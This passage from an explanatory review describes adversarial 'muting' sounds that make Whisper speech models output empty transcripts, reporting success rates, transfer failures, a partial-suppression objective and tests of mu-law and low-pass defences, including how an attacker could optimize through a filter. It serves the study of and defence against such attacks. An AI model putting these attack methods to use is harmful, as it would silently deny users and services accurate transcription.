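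The sound must also be long and loud enough to work. Shortening it reduced the success rate most on the larger versions and the multilingual ones. At about 0.16 seconds, the success rate was close to zero on every multilingual version.

### Where the muting sound stops working

The sounds worked on other kinds of speech without retraining, with success rates of at least 92% on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and a set of Common Voice recordings. The sounds were less reliable when Whisper had to translate French, German, Russian or Korean into English. They still muted 94% to 99.9% of recordings on the tiny version, but only 11% to 51% on the medium version. This test changed both the language and the task, so it doesn't show which weakened the attack.

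A sound made for one size of Whisper didn't work on another. The sounds for the tiny and medium versions muted 0% of recordings on every other size tested. Raina and colleagues compared how the models represent different tokens, and they attribute the failure to the end-of-text token having no sound. Every model learns a similar place among other words for a word such as "zoo" because it has a sound. Each model represents the end-of-text token differently, so the attack finds a sound that works only for that model.

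Training one sound on several models helped only partly. A sound trained on all four English-only versions muted 95% of recordings on tiny and 98% on medium, but none on base or small.

### Partial suppression

In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) tested whether the sound could be quieter or shorter. They attacked the English-only tiny and small versions of Whisper, using 500 training recordings of TED talks and 250 test recordings.

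They confirmed that a sound before the speech can mute Whisper, and found that it can be quieter than in the 2024 experiments. With samples limited to 0.5% of full scale (164 steps), which is 12 dB below the earlier limit, the sound muted 100% of recordings on the tiny version and 97.9% on small. Halving the limit to 82 steps reduced the success rates to 74.2% on tiny and 9.4% on small, so the threshold for small lies between 82 and 164 steps. The sound worked best at the very beginning of the recording. When they inserted it half a second in, it muted fewer than one recording in ten.

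They then relaxed the goal. Complete suppression requires the end-of-text token to come first. Partial suppression raises its probability at each of the first T positions:

maximize the average over t = 1 to T of log P( token t = end of text )

The decoder may now output a few words before it stops. If the speaker says "the meeting starts at noon", a transcript that ends after "the meeting" would count as progress. The attacker doesn't choose which words disappear, so this differs from the selective deletion that Fang and colleagues studied.

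The table compares the two goals on the tiny version. The transcripts averaged 122 characters without an attack. (The paper doesn't name the unit, but *Muting Whisper* gives an average of 24 words for recordings from a later release of the same collection, so 122 is almost certainly a count of characters.)

| Limit, share of full scale | Length of sound | Empty, complete goal | Characters left, complete goal | Empty, partial goal | Characters left, partial goal |
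|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.64 s | 74.2% | 32 | 43.2% | 71 |
| 0.5% | 0.64 s | 100% | 0 | 96.4% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.4 s | 80.4% | 22 | 97.9% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 s | 37.6% | 80 | 87.6% | 11 |
| 0.5% | 0.2 s | 21.6% | 100 | 6.2% | 108 |

The partial goal worked better with sounds of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, where it also produced more empty transcripts. It didn't allow a quieter sound, since at the lower limit of 0.25% it left more than twice as much text as the complete goal did.

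Wong and Shen nevertheless suggest that partial suppression works at 0.125% of full scale, citing a word error rate of 97% on the tiny model. That rate is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The transcripts still had 110 of their 122 characters, and BLEU, a score for how closely two texts match, had fallen only from 0.648 to 0.561. If nearly every word had been wrong, BLEU would have been close to zero.

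On the small version, partial suppression at 0.5% of full scale emptied only 4% of transcripts, compared with 97.9% for the complete goal. Wong and Shen say the optimization on this model didn't converge in the computing time they had. They ran most experiments only once, so even the partial goal's advantage on the tiny version needs to be replicated.

### Defences against muting

The sounds rarely work on more than one model. Wong and Shen, for instance, found that muting sounds made for the tiny model had no effect on the small model, and vice versa. A service could therefore transcribe each recording with several models and compare the results. Raina and colleagues mention this defence but point out that it needs more computation with each added model.

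They tested two defences that need less computing. The tests used the tiny version and a complete-suppression sound of 0.64 seconds at 0.5% of full scale. The first defence was mu-law compression, a telephone technique that stores quiet samples more precisely than loud ones. With this compression, every transcript was still empty.

This isn't surprising, because neighbouring levels in 8-bit mu-law audio are only about 6 to 13 steps apart at the volume of the attack, whose samples reach 164 steps. The printed equations also don't include rounding, so if the code followed them exactly, compressing and then expanding the audio would have restored the original samples.

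The second defence was a low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a chosen cut-off. The recordings contain frequencies up to 8 kHz.

| Cut-off | Empty transcripts | Characters left |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 0 |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 1 |
| 7.25 kHz | 55% | 66 |
| 7 kHz | 35% | 91 |
| 6.5 kHz | 37% | 88 |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% | 58 |
| 5.5 kHz | 68.5% | 40 |
| 5 kHz | 55% | 56 |

At 7 kHz, the filter prevented complete muting for about two thirds of the recordings. It did almost no harm to normal speech, whose word error rate was 56.2% with the filter and 56.9% without it. (The same model had an error rate of about 37% in the other experiments, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

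The attack became more effective again at cut-offs below 6.5 kHz, although lower cut-offs remove more of the attack sound and so should protect at least as well. Wong and Shen don't explain this, and they didn't test the filter against partial suppression.

The attacker in these tests also didn't know about the filter. A low-pass filter has a simple gradient, so an attacker could include it in the optimization, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression.
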